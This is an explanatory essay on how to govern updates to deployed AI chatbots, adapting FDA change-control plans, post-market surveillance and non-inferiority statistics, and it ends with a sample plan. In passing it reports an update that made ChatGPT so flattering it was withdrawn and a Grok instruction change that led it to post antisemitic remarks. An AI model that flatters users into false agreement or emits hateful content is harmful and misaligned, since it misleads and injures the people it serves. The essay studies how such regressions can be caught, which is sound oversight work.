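# Governing AI model updates with pre-agreed change plans and statistical monitoring

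## What changes when a deployed model is updated, and what medicine offers

After releasing a chatbot or coding assistant, a company continues to retrain the model behind it, rewrite the model's instructions and replace the software that runs it, often without changing the product's name. Most updates improve something, but some also make the model worse in ways that tests before release missed, such as making it more flattering or more careless with facts. Medicine has dealt with two related problems for longer. Regulators of medical software let a manufacturer agree in advance which updates it may make and which tests each must pass. Drug-safety agencies search reports of harm for patterns that clinical trials were too small or too short to reveal. Both methods could in principle be applied to AI models, though neither was developed for products that a billion people use for everything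 from recipes to legal questions.

### What can change

A large language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to continue a text. Developers change the weights by further training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this is done for ChatGPT. Engineers train a base model on example answers. Then they have it respond to prompts, score the responses for correctness, safety and appeal to users, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, went through five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. Each update typically combined many small adjustments that teams had tested separately. An update in April 2025 made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

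The harness is the product layer around the weights: the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's input), the default settings, the memory and the tools. Changing the harness can alter behavior as much as changing the weights. On July 7, 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a code change that brought discarded instructions back into use in its chatbot Grok, including one to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. Grok was soon posting antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on the social network X. The update stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), and xAI found the lines responsible by experimenting with the instructions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a run of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in the harness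 of the company's coding product.

Developers also constantly change the software and hardware that run the model, mostly to save money. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes routing each request by geography, spare capacity and type of chip, and constantly tuning the rules for doing so. OpenAI's engineers also had the model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the low-level programs that carry out its own arithmetic, which helped to cut serving costs by 20%. Such changes should not affect the model's answers, but sometimes they do. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports a week-long investigation of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which found that some older hardware gave slightly worse results. It also found a bug in the step that selects the next piece of text, which made some answers switch language in mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of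 sessions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the company's own serving software and hardware in August and September 2025. Users therefore interact with the served model, meaning the weights together with the software and hardware that run them.

The product's name doesn't reliably show what has changed. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary chats in ChatGPT, but not in Codex or in ChatGPT Work, its product for longer tasks. From that day the same name covered two versions, although OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the split.

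### Three things called drift

People who monitor AI systems call almost any change over time "drift", including changes in users' inputs, in the model itself, and in its performance. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, uses "model drift" to mean a loss of performance, although several of the causes it lists don't change the model.

A model's performance can change even when the model does not. If a diagnostic model trained on elderly patients is used in a clinic full of young ones, the distribution of inputs changes while the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same. An outbreak can raise the prevalence of a disease, which changes how often each answer is correct. A medical body can also rewrite its guidelines so that the correct answer for the same patient changes, making an unchanged model wrong. Similarly,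 part of what Codex users took for a worse model was a change in how they used it, which new features had encouraged. Tibo's team found no single large fault behind the complaints, but it found that users were attaching more outside tools to the agent and that more sessions ran long enough for the system to compress the conversation into a summary and continue from it. Performance fell with each compression.

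To isolate a change in the model, a tester gives the same prompts to the old and new versions. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so some answers would differ even between two runs of the same version, and only differences beyond that baseline are a sign of change. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 took a radiology exam twice, some months apart, and chose a different answer to 25.5% of the questions. That figure includes the random variation, so not all of it can be attributed to a change in the model.

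Guan and colleagues define a model's performance as degraded when its score on recent cases falls below its score on the original validation data by more than a preset threshold. The choice of score affects which problems monitoring can detect. Researchers who followed seven models for predicting acute kidney injury over nine years found that the models continued to rank patients correctly by risk, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates of injury. A hospital that monitored only the ranking would have missed this drift. Where nobody knows the correct answers, as in most chatbot conversations, monitoring can only compare outputs from different periods, which can show that the outputs have changed but not whether they have become worse.

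### Behavioral regression

A behavioral regression is a change for the worse in how a deployed model acts after a change to the system. It differs from a loss of capability, which reduces what the model can do even with a suitable prompt. For example, a model can become more flattering while still solving as many equations as before.

The response to a 2023 study shows how easily the two are confused. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that the June version did much worse at saying whether a number was prime. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had lost ability. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the study, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, and added 500 that were not. The March version answered "prime" to nearly everything, the June version answered "not prime", and neither did the arithmetic.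 The model's usual answer had changed, and because the original test contained only primes, the change showed up as a drop in accuracy.

The reply's explanation was that the long, expensive first stage of training gives a model its capabilities, and cheaper later tuning brings them out or suppresses them. That division is less clear now, because developers also use later training to improve problem-solving, but later tuning can still change a model's behavior while leaving its capabilities intact. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also found that the June version wrapped its computer code in extra text, so the output no longer ran without editing. The extra text may have helped someone reading the answer in a chat window, but it would have broken a company's software if that software fed the output straight into another program.

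Judging whether an update has made a model worse therefore requires a measure, and a developer who chooses it after seeing the results can usually find one that makes the update look good. Users are poorly placed to supply their own measure. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) describe users who have learned from experience when to trust a system but cannot tell why the same input gives a different output after an update. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that announcing every change would not solve this problem because nobody could read all the notices.

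### Two methods from medicine

The change plan was developed because medical-device law did not suit software that learns. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and a manufacturer that later makes a significant change to its software may have to apply again. This worked tolerably for what the agency calls "locked" algorithms, which give the same result each time for the same input and do not change with use. The AI products it had allowed onto the market by 2019 were typically locked. Under the same rules, an algorithm that kept learning from new patients would need repeated reviews as it was retrained. FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* suggested in 2019 that manufacturers set out the intended changes, and the method for making and checking them,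 ahead of time. The idea became final guidance in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The EU's AI Act takes a related approach. As Ferrario and Hatherley explain, a change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment if the original one did not foresee it and it affects the system's purpose or its compliance with the rules. The set of changes that need no new review is the update envelope. A chatbot fits the FDA's two categories awkwardly because its weights stay fixed between updates, as in a locked algorithm, but it can give different answers to the same question.

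Drug surveillance began with harms that trials had missed. The best-known case is thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and caused severe limb malformations in thousands of children whose mothers had taken it in pregnancy. After its withdrawal in 1961, several countries set up schemes for doctors to report suspected side effects, including Britain in 1964. These schemes would have been needed even with better trials, because trials can miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them suffers a given harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean thousands of injuries among millions of users. A six-month trial of any size will also miss harms that take years to develop. The problem of rare harms is worse for AI. A failure that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 will almost certainly not appear in a test of 3,000 prompts,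 but it would affect about 10,000 of the billion people who use ChatGPT each week even if each had only one conversation. Reporting schemes are limited because nobody knows how many harms go unreported. Analysts partly work around this by checking whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product.

### The statistics both methods need

Suppose a developer suspects that an update has made a model more likely to agree with users. Testers write 1,000 prompts in which the user asserts something false, and count how often the model agrees. The old version agrees 100 times and the new one 115 times. The model may have become worse, or the old version might also have agreed 115 times if tested again.

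The null hypothesis is the second possibility, that both versions have the same underlying rate and the gap is due to chance. If that rate is 10%, the gap between two such runs will be within about 2.6 percentage points 95 times in 100. A tester who flags any larger gap will therefore raise a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between versions that do not differ. The gap here is 1.5 points, so the tester would not flag it.

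Silence proves little, though. Power is the probability that a test sounds the alarm when the model really has changed, and it depends on the size of the change. Had the true rate risen from 10% to 12%, this test would have caught the rise about one time in three. To catch it four times in five, a common target in clinical trials, the testers would need some 3,800 prompts for each version. A confidence interval makes the uncertainty visible by giving the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. For 100 against 115, the 95% interval runs from an improvement of 1.2 points to a deterioration of 4.2. (This arithmetic treats the two sets of answers as independent. Giving both versions the same prompts usually narrows the range.)

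A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer decides beforehand how large a loss still counts as "no worse", say 3 points, and releases the update only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below that margin. With 1,000 prompts the update fails, because a loss of 4.2 points remains possible. If the testers use 4,000 prompts per version and find the same rates, 10% and 11.5%, the interval shrinks to between 0.1 and 2.9 points, and the update passes. It passes even though the data now show, by the usual standard, that the new version is worse, because the loss is smaller than the developer agreed to tolerate. A second update that raised the rate from 11.5% to 13% would also pass. A long series of such updates can add up to a decline that nobody would have approved all at once, which statisticians call bio-creep.

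Monitoring after release is also difficult because each repeated check is another chance for a false alarm. A weekly check with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on fresh data from a model that never changes, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in twenty weeks (1 − 0.95²⁰). If each check instead uses all the data gathered so far, the checks overlap and this chance rises more slowly, to about 14% after five checks and 19% after ten. Monitoring forty kinds of behavior at once has much the same effect as checking forty times. The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence at each check, but real regressions then take longer to detect. Anthropic faced the same underlying problem in both of its incidents, when the first complaints were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback.

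Slow testing before release also has a drawback, because it delays good updates along with bad ones. On OpenAI's internal set of financial, medical and legal prompts, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol than with the older GPT-5.5 Instant. Each extra month of checking would have exposed users to the older model's mistakes for another month. A change plan and monitoring of user reports would surely catch some regressions, but to judge them we need to know which ones they would catch together, how soon after the update, and with how many false alarms and how much delay to improvements.

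## What a change plan for a medical algorithm contains

In the United States, a manufacturer that expects to keep changing a medical algorithm can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the device. The FDA reviews the two together. If it authorizes them, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without applying again, as long as it tests each one as the plan requires. The plan's Description of Modifications lists the changes, its Modification Protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test them, and its Impact Assessment compares their benefits and risks.

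### From discussion paper to law

AI devices most often reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale (the predicate). High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show safety and effectiveness directly. The De Novo route is for new kinds of lower-risk device that have no predicate.

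*Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notes that under the FDA's 2019 proposal, a change in the device's intended use would still have restarted the review. Congress gave change plans an explicit legal basis on December 29, 2022, when it added section 515C to the device law. The FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023 and final guidance in December 2024, then reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. The FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), a separate guidance that was still a draft in May 2026, would extend the method to devices without AI.

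Section 515C removes the need for a new submission when a change is consistent with an authorized plan. Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, the FDA may clear a plan through the 510(k) route only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes and would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. A manufacturer therefore can't get a weak device onto the market by promising to fix it later. A company that names the device as its own product's predicate must compare that product with the version the FDA reviewed, without any changes made under the plan. Otherwise each new device could inherit changes that no regulator had examined.

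The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law. However, according to the FDA, departing from an authorized plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which allows the agency to seize it or seek an injunction.

### The Description of Modifications

The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. It describes three types of change that may be suitable. The manufacturer may retrain the model on new data of the same kind to improve its accuracy. It may let the device accept inputs from new sources, such as another make of scanner, or add a limited new input, such as the patient's age. It may also adapt the device to a subgroup of the patients already covered, once there is enough data on them.

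All these changes have to stay within the device's intended use. With few exceptions, they should also stay within its indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients for which the manufacturer markets it. The agency sets these limits because it would struggle to judge in advance whether a device would still be safe and effective for a new use.

In the description, the manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether a person or the software itself will put the changes into effect, and whether every hospital will get the same version. If a ventilator program will be tuned separately to each hospital's patients, for example, the plan has to explain which local conditions justify a local version. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates but suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go.

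### The Modification Protocol

The protocol has four components, and the manufacturer must address all of them for each planned change. The FDA suggests a table linking each change to the methods that apply to it, so that no change lacks a test.

The protocol first covers data management. Developers use training data to build models, tuning data to choose between them, and test data to measure the chosen model's performance. The FDA wants the test data kept from the developers and generally collected at different hospitals from the training and tuning data. If a manufacturer reuses test data, the FDA also asks how it will prevent developers from learning too much about them. A developer who repeatedly adjusts a model after seeing its test score can end up with one that works well only for the patients in the test data. Replacing the test data avoids this and keeps the test representative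 of current patients, but makes it harder to compare the scores of successive versions. The protocol also defines the reference standard, the best available way to establish the correct answer, such as a biopsy or the agreed reading of several specialists.

The re-training component specifies which parts of the model may change and what will trigger re-training, such as a fixed schedule, a set amount of new data or a drift in the inputs.

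The performance evaluation component matters most for catching regressions. For each change, the manufacturer specifies the study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. The tests have to cover the intended improvement and any other specification the change might affect. The FDA asks how the manufacturer will ensure that a gain in one measure, such as sensitivity (the share of real cases the device detects), does not cause an unacceptable loss in another, such as specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears).

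The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. The comparison with the original protects against bio-creep, the accumulation of small losses over successive updates. If the plan allows a loss of 3 points and every update loses 2, the second update is 4 points below the original and fails that comparison, although it would pass against the version before it (ignoring sampling error).

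Comparing an update with the last version also catches updates that lose earlier gains. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, built software for managing updates to medical AI and tested it on a series of sepsis-prediction models, some of which they deliberately trained on disturbed data. The first model detected 72.3% of sepsis cases, the seventh 80.9% and the eighth 70.2%. The eighth was only 2.1 points below the original, but a hospital switching to it from the seventh would have lost almost 11 points. Specificity rose from 88.1% to 95.0% at the same step, so part of the loss was a trade for fewer false alarms. Under the FDA's guidance, each plan defines how much loss is acceptable in either comparison.

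If an update fails its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it must record the failure and must not implement the update. Baumhardt (2025), a regulatory specialist at a law firm, points out in the commentary *Small Change* that the final version added the word "unresolvable". The manufacturer may now test again if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, presumably such as a corrupted data file. This is reasonable, but it could let a bad update through. An update with only a 5% chance of passing one test has nearly a 10% chance of passing if the manufacturer finds a reason to test it a second time on fresh data.

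Rejecting an update leaves the old version running, and the old version may be failing too. The software that Afdideh's team built therefore checks separately whether to release the new model and whether the model already in use is still safe. In one simulated round with badly corrupted data, it rejected the new model and raised an alarm about the old one.

The last component, update procedures, covers how the manufacturer will install the new version, revise the labeling, tell users what has changed and watch for harm afterwards. The guidance's appendix lists questions for the manufacturer to consider, including whether users will be able to decline an update, whether the version number will appear alongside the device's results, how the manufacturer will track adverse events for each update, and whether there will be criteria for a rollback. The FDA accepts that some of these questions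 will not apply to every device.

### The Impact Assessment

The Impact Assessment compares the unchanged device with a version that includes each change on its own. It sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some groups of patients, and explains how the planned tests control those risks. It then considers how the changes affect one another and what effect they have together.

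Combined effects need separate attention because changes that are harmless alone can cause harm together. Suppose one update retrains a model to detect fainter abnormalities and another makes it compatible with a new scanner. Each might pass its own test, yet the more sensitive model could mistake the new scanner's image noise for disease. A plan with five changes allows 31 combinations of one or more, and the guidance does not ask for an analysis of every one. The manufacturer writes the assessment before the updates exist, so it can only predict their effects. The updates are tested later under the Modification Protocol, which should provide for testing the whole device after each change and with the planned changes combined.

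### The decision for each update

When an update is ready, the manufacturer itself decides whether the plan covers it. The manufacturer first checks whether the Description of Modifications lists the change, and then whether it made and tested the change as the Modification Protocol requires. If both are true, it documents the change and releases the update.

If the plan does not list the change, the ordinary device rules apply. A significant change needs a new submission, while a minor one usually needs only the manufacturer's own records. If the plan lists the change but the manufacturer departs from the protocol, the change will probably need a new submission, because a plan only contains changes that would otherwise have needed one. Good results do not make up for a departure from the protocol. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker of ventilator software retrains its model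 as planned but has to use a reference standard other than the one in the protocol, and the update needs a new review for that reason alone.

The FDA expects that changing an authorized plan will also generally require a new submission, so a manufacturer can't avoid the plan's limits by editing it. Skipping a planned change, or submitting it for ordinary review instead, does not count as a deviation from the plan.

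### A patient monitor

In the guidance's example, intensive care software reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Its plan requires a statistically significant fall in the false-alarm rate and requires sensitivity to stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's.

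The guidance leaves the values blank, but suppose a device catches 90% of episodes of instability and the margin is 3 points. The retrained model catches 89% in testing. If the manufacturer tested each version on 1,000 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for the loss extends to 3.7 points, and the update fails. With 2,000 episodes per version, it extends to 2.9 points, and the update passes if the fall in false alarms is also significant. (As before, this treats the two sets of results as independent.) The margin is as much a clinical judgment as a statistical one. In this example, it allows up to 30 more missed emergencies in every 1,000 in exchange for an alarm that staff are less likely to ignore. The manufacturer and the FDA agree to this trade-off before anyone has seen the new model's results.

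In the guidance's first scenario, the retrained model meets both criteria, so the manufacturer updates the labeling, tells users and releases the new version without a submission. In the second, retraining leaves sensitivity and false alarms unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins and wants to advertise this. The manufacturer needs a new submission because the plan contains no such claim and no method for testing it. The guidance doesn't discuss whether the manufacturer could release the same model without mentioning the new ability.

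The FDA's other hypothetical examples draw the line in similar places.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Running on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications | Using a thermographic camera, or offering the software directly to patients |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and compatibility with more X-ray machines | Also detecting a collapsed lung |
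| Imaging system sold with a drug that highlights cancer | Processing images 20% faster with equivalent accuracy | Using data from patients outside the intended population, or a different dose of the drug |

### How many devices have a plan

Most AI devices do not have a change plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found 28 plans among 168 devices (16.7%) for 2024 alone. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. The last two counts imply at least 50 plans in 2024 and 2025, more than Dabek and colleagues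 found in three years. Poor records may partly explain the difference. For 9 of the 34 radiology devices, the FDA's public database and the device's own summary disagreed, and the researchers had to resolve the discrepancy manually.

The radiology review found that most of the listed changes involved retraining the algorithm on new data, making it compatible with more equipment or optimizing it. These changes are modest and fall within the types that the FDA suggests.

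A manufacturer that plans no significant changes has no use for a change plan, so low uptake does not show that the method fails. Dabek and colleagues nevertheless call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices. They found that manufacturers with differing levels of experience had gotten plans authorized, and concluded that an unidentified barrier was holding the others back, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

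### What happened after updates

No published study appears to have examined how patients or devices fared after an update made under a change plan. The closest evidence is a test on old cases of one update to Fibresolve, Imvaria's software for analyzing chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorized the first version together with a change plan in 2024. For the second version, Imvaria added another image model and three inputs: age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air the patient can breathe out. If any of these inputs is missing, the software uses the first version.

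In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, or three more cases found, and specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%, or three fewer false positives. The two versions disagreed about ten patients, and judging by these figures, the new one was right about eight of them. The improvement was not statistically significant, but the plan required only that the new version meet the original device's targets for sensitivity and specificity and be no more than 10 points worse than the first version on either measure. The update passed. For sensitivity, the 95% interval ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, well within the 10-point limit.

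A margin of 10 points is generous for a device that finds 41% of cases. A new version that truly found only 32% would have counted as no worse, although it would miss about seven more of the 83 patients. The margin came from the lower end of the confidence interval for the first version's performance, so uncertainty about the first version made the test easier for the new one to pass.

The choice of patients also limits the result. The study reused the 300 patients whose results had supported the first authorization, and their records date from 2005 to 2018. Reusing them makes the comparison precise, because each patient serves as their own control, but it can't show how the new version performs on patients in clinics today. Imvaria also took part in the study. The results show that a manufacturer can carry an update through the procedure, but they don't show whether the procedure would have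 stopped a bad update.

### Criticisms and replies

Some critics want plans to cover more. Baumhardt regrets that a manufacturer cannot establish a plan through a Special 510(k), a quicker review for changes to a company's own device, although it can amend an existing plan that way. The larger complaint is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer could foresee years earlier, which excludes new techniques and unexpected abilities. The FDA replies that it can authorize in advance only the changes it can assess beforehand, and that more comprehensive testing could support a broader set. Having a plan also doesn't disadvantage a manufacturer with an unforeseen improvement, since the ordinary route remains open. The Fibresolve update, which added an entire new model and three inputs, suggests that plans can cover more than the guidance's cautious examples. A narrower plan makes regressions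 easier to catch, though, because each added type of change brings another set of side effects that the tests have to anticipate.

A more serious objection is that manufacturers police themselves. The manufacturer decides whether the plan covers an update, runs the tests, judges whether a failure was resolvable and keeps the records. The FDA does not intend to re-examine these changes even when the manufacturer next applies for something else. Defenders answer that the manufacturer must still follow the rest of device law. *AI Policy Roadmap* (2025), from the device makers' trade association AdvaMed, points out that AI devices, like any others, are subject to adverse-event reporting and quality-system rules. The FDA can also refuse a plan in some cases if the manufacturer has a poor record on quality.

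These safeguards work best against obvious failures. Afdideh and colleagues note that adverse-event systems would miss a gradual loss of accuracy because it is not a reportable event. They also object that neither US nor EU rules specify which measures and thresholds should trigger an update or a rollback. A single national threshold would make little sense for devices as different as a skin camera and a sepsis alarm, so the FDA reviews acceptance criteria that each manufacturer proposes. This approach depends heavily on a review that outsiders mostly cannot check.

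The FDA recommends publishing the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance requirements and the means of informing users, apart from trade secrets. Among the plans that Dabek and colleagues examined, 90% reported a list of changes, 83% a protocol, 74% a way of notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. Of the plans with a way of notifying users, 70% used changes to the labeling or instructions, which clinicians may not reread, and only 33% used a notice in the software. The radiology review scored public documents on an eight-point scale based on the FDA's guidance, and scores ranged from 0 to 8, with a mean of 5. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring of performance or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining, though some manufacturers may have given the FDA these details in confidence. The review argues that the agency should make standardized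 reporting a condition of authorizing a plan, which would at least let hospitals see what a manufacturer had promised to test.

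## Writing a change plan for a general-purpose model

A change plan for a medical device depends on facts that a chatbot's developer can't supply about its own product. The maker of a skin-lesion program states what the program is for and which patients it serves, and a biopsy can show whether its answer was right. ChatGPT has no such statement. People ask it to debug code, interpret a blood test or comment on a breakup message, and the person asking could be a surgeon or a twelve-year-old. For many requests, there are no experts to judge the reply, or the experts would disagree about which reply is best.

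### The problem of open-ended use

A medical device's intended use limits which updates its change plan can cover. An update that lets feeding-tube software detect collapsed lungs falls outside that limit, but a general-purpose chatbot has no such limit, even if an update makes it better at reading X-rays. A device manufacturer also knows which patients' data to test on and can count errors against a reference standard. Without a defined use, patient population and reference standard, a change plan for a general-purpose model could become a formality. The developer would pick a few behaviors and show that they had not worsened, but would learn nothing about the thousands of others.

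The FDA faces a milder form of this problem with medical devices built on generative AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the agency acknowledged that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test, MedTech Dive reported. It is considering an approach based on how doctors are assessed. Examiners test a doctor's core skills rather than every possible case, and supervised practice then shows whether the doctor can use those skills. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten skills that the FDA might test, including recognizing emergencies, admitting uncertainty and giving consistent answers when the user rephrases a question.

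The analogy with doctors is imperfect. Exams work for people partly because someone who answers hard questions well rarely fails easy ones, but language models sometimes do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to broad claims of "competency" and asks for tests of the specific tasks a device should perform. Such tests are reasonable for a medical device, whose maker can list its tasks, but nobody can list every task a general chatbot might be given.

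Testing an update is easier than testing a new product, though, because the developer only has to show that the new version is no worse than the old one. For some behaviors, testers can also write prompts with a known right answer. If a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, agreeing is wrong whatever the user wants the information for. Contested questions are harder to test. For medical questions with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing a model's answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with a "median clinician". A chatbot developer could similarly ask a panel to judge replies without knowing which version produced them. But people tend to like being agreed with, so the panel might well prefer the more flattering version, and the developer would need to test for flattery separately.

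*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) argues that acceptance criteria should follow from a specification of what the product must do, and that the FDA has not explained how to write one for a device with such varied outputs. Writing a specification for a general chatbot is harder still. The change plan can protect only the behaviors its writers thought to list, so other regressions will have to be caught after release.

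### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is not guidance, even in draft, and it proposes no policy changes. It also leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. It also notes that the first change plans appeared as early as 2020, well before Congress gave them a legal basis, so practice may again change before the rules do.

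The FDA's main idea for updates is re-benchmarking. After a change to the model, prompts, guardrails or document retrieval, the manufacturer would repeat the tests that the device passed before its first release and compare the results with the originals. The agency would want tests of the product as users receive it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". (A foundation model is a general model, such as GPT-5.6, on which other companies build products.) This would catch regressions caused by the software around the model as well as by retraining. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA thinks predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) may help with some changes but accepts that changes to generative AI are hard to specify fully in advance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach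 for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of options for other changes, from a note in the manufacturer's records to FDA authorization before the update.

After release, the manufacturer could repeat the tests periodically, watch for drift in performance and have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations. The clinicians could notice problems that nobody had written a test for, but they would mostly find common ones, because a small sample misses rare faults just as tests before release do. The FDA asks whether AI "supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, which would allow much larger samples, but those agents would need testing too.

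The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, proposed this trade at an FDA meeting in 2024. It argues that a study before release measures one version on one group of patients, months before launch, whereas monitoring can catch failures that no study would predict. That is true, but patients are exposed to those failures until someone notices them. Lenz doubts that the FDA will accept the trade. Earlier guidance already allowed post-release data to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option.

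Chatbot developers already release updates after limited testing and watch what happens. In the United States and the EU, no regulator has to approve a chatbot before release, so regulators have no pre-release review to relax in exchange for better monitoring. They would have to require the monitoring outright or offer developers something else in return.

When a device is built on another company's model, the supplier can change the model without the device maker doing anything. The FDA asks how device makers could detect such updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. In 2024, Innolitics asked the agency whether rerunning a fixed test every night would be enough. The FDA is also considering a voluntary "master file", in which a model's developer would give the agency confidential information about the model, including commitments to announce updates.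 Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications.

The FDA took comments until October 19, 2026, and received more than 500, with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. Provider groups asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for a device's safety and performance, saying developers are best placed to evaluate it, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). The Chamber of Commerce worried that sharp lines between risk categories could lead companies to design products around the lines instead of the risks. The device makers' association AdvaMed had already opposed prescriptive monitoring rules in comments on an earlier FDA request, arguing that no single approach would suit every device, according to MedTech Dive.

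### A sample plan

The plan below is for a company that retrains its chat assistant every month or two. The plan's numbers are illustrative and don't come from a regulator or developer.

| Term | Sample plan (all numbers illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Scope | Retraining one chat assistant from the same base model, for six months or four updates, whichever comes first |
| Permitted changes | New training examples of the kinds already in use; changes of up to 10% in how much an existing training signal counts |
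| Excluded changes | A new training signal, base model or tool; any change to memory; a new system prompt in the same release |
| Purpose | The company names the intended improvement before training and releases the update only if tests show it |
| Tests | 10,000 prompts for each of five behaviors, comparing the update with the version at the start of the plan and with the latest release |
| Rollout | 1% of users for three days, then 10% for seven days, then everyone; the old version stays ready for another 30 days |
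| Rollback trigger | In live conversations, the new version is worse than the old one by more than the margin on any behavior, in two daily checks in a row; or either person who signed the update orders a rollback |
| Notice | The company tells users when any measured rate moves by more than 1 point in either direction |
| Signatures | The heads of product and of evaluation sign each update; an outside evaluator signs the plan and any amendment |

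The five behaviors are all failures, so a lower rate is better.

| Behavior | Rate at the start (illustrative) | Largest accepted rise (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with a user's false statement | 10% | 2 points |
| Including a false statement in a factual answer | 8% | 2 points |
| Not urging a user who describes an emergency to get help | 2% | 1 point |
| Refusing a harmless request | 5% | 2 points |
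| Ignoring an instruction about format | 5% | 2 points |

Since the plan can't specify what the assistant is for, it limits what goes into training. A new training signal is the riskiest change, because training pushes the model toward whatever scores well on that signal, in every kind of conversation. The update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The 10% limit stops the company from getting much the same effect by greatly strengthening an old signal, though the exact figure is arbitrary. New tools and memory put the assistant in situations that existing tests don't cover. For example, a test with single prompts can't show how the assistant behaves when it remembers months of conversation. The system prompt could have its own change plan, since releasing prompt changes separately makes it easier to tell which change caused a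 problem.

The plan expires after six months or four updates so that someone has to reconsider the tests. The next plan should keep the same baseline unless the outside evaluator agrees to a new one. Comparing each update with the first version prevents bio-creep within a plan, but if every new plan reset the baseline, each could permit another loss of 2 points and bio-creep would return across plans. The plan also requires each update to have a named improvement so that users don't bear the risk of an update that doesn't benefit them.

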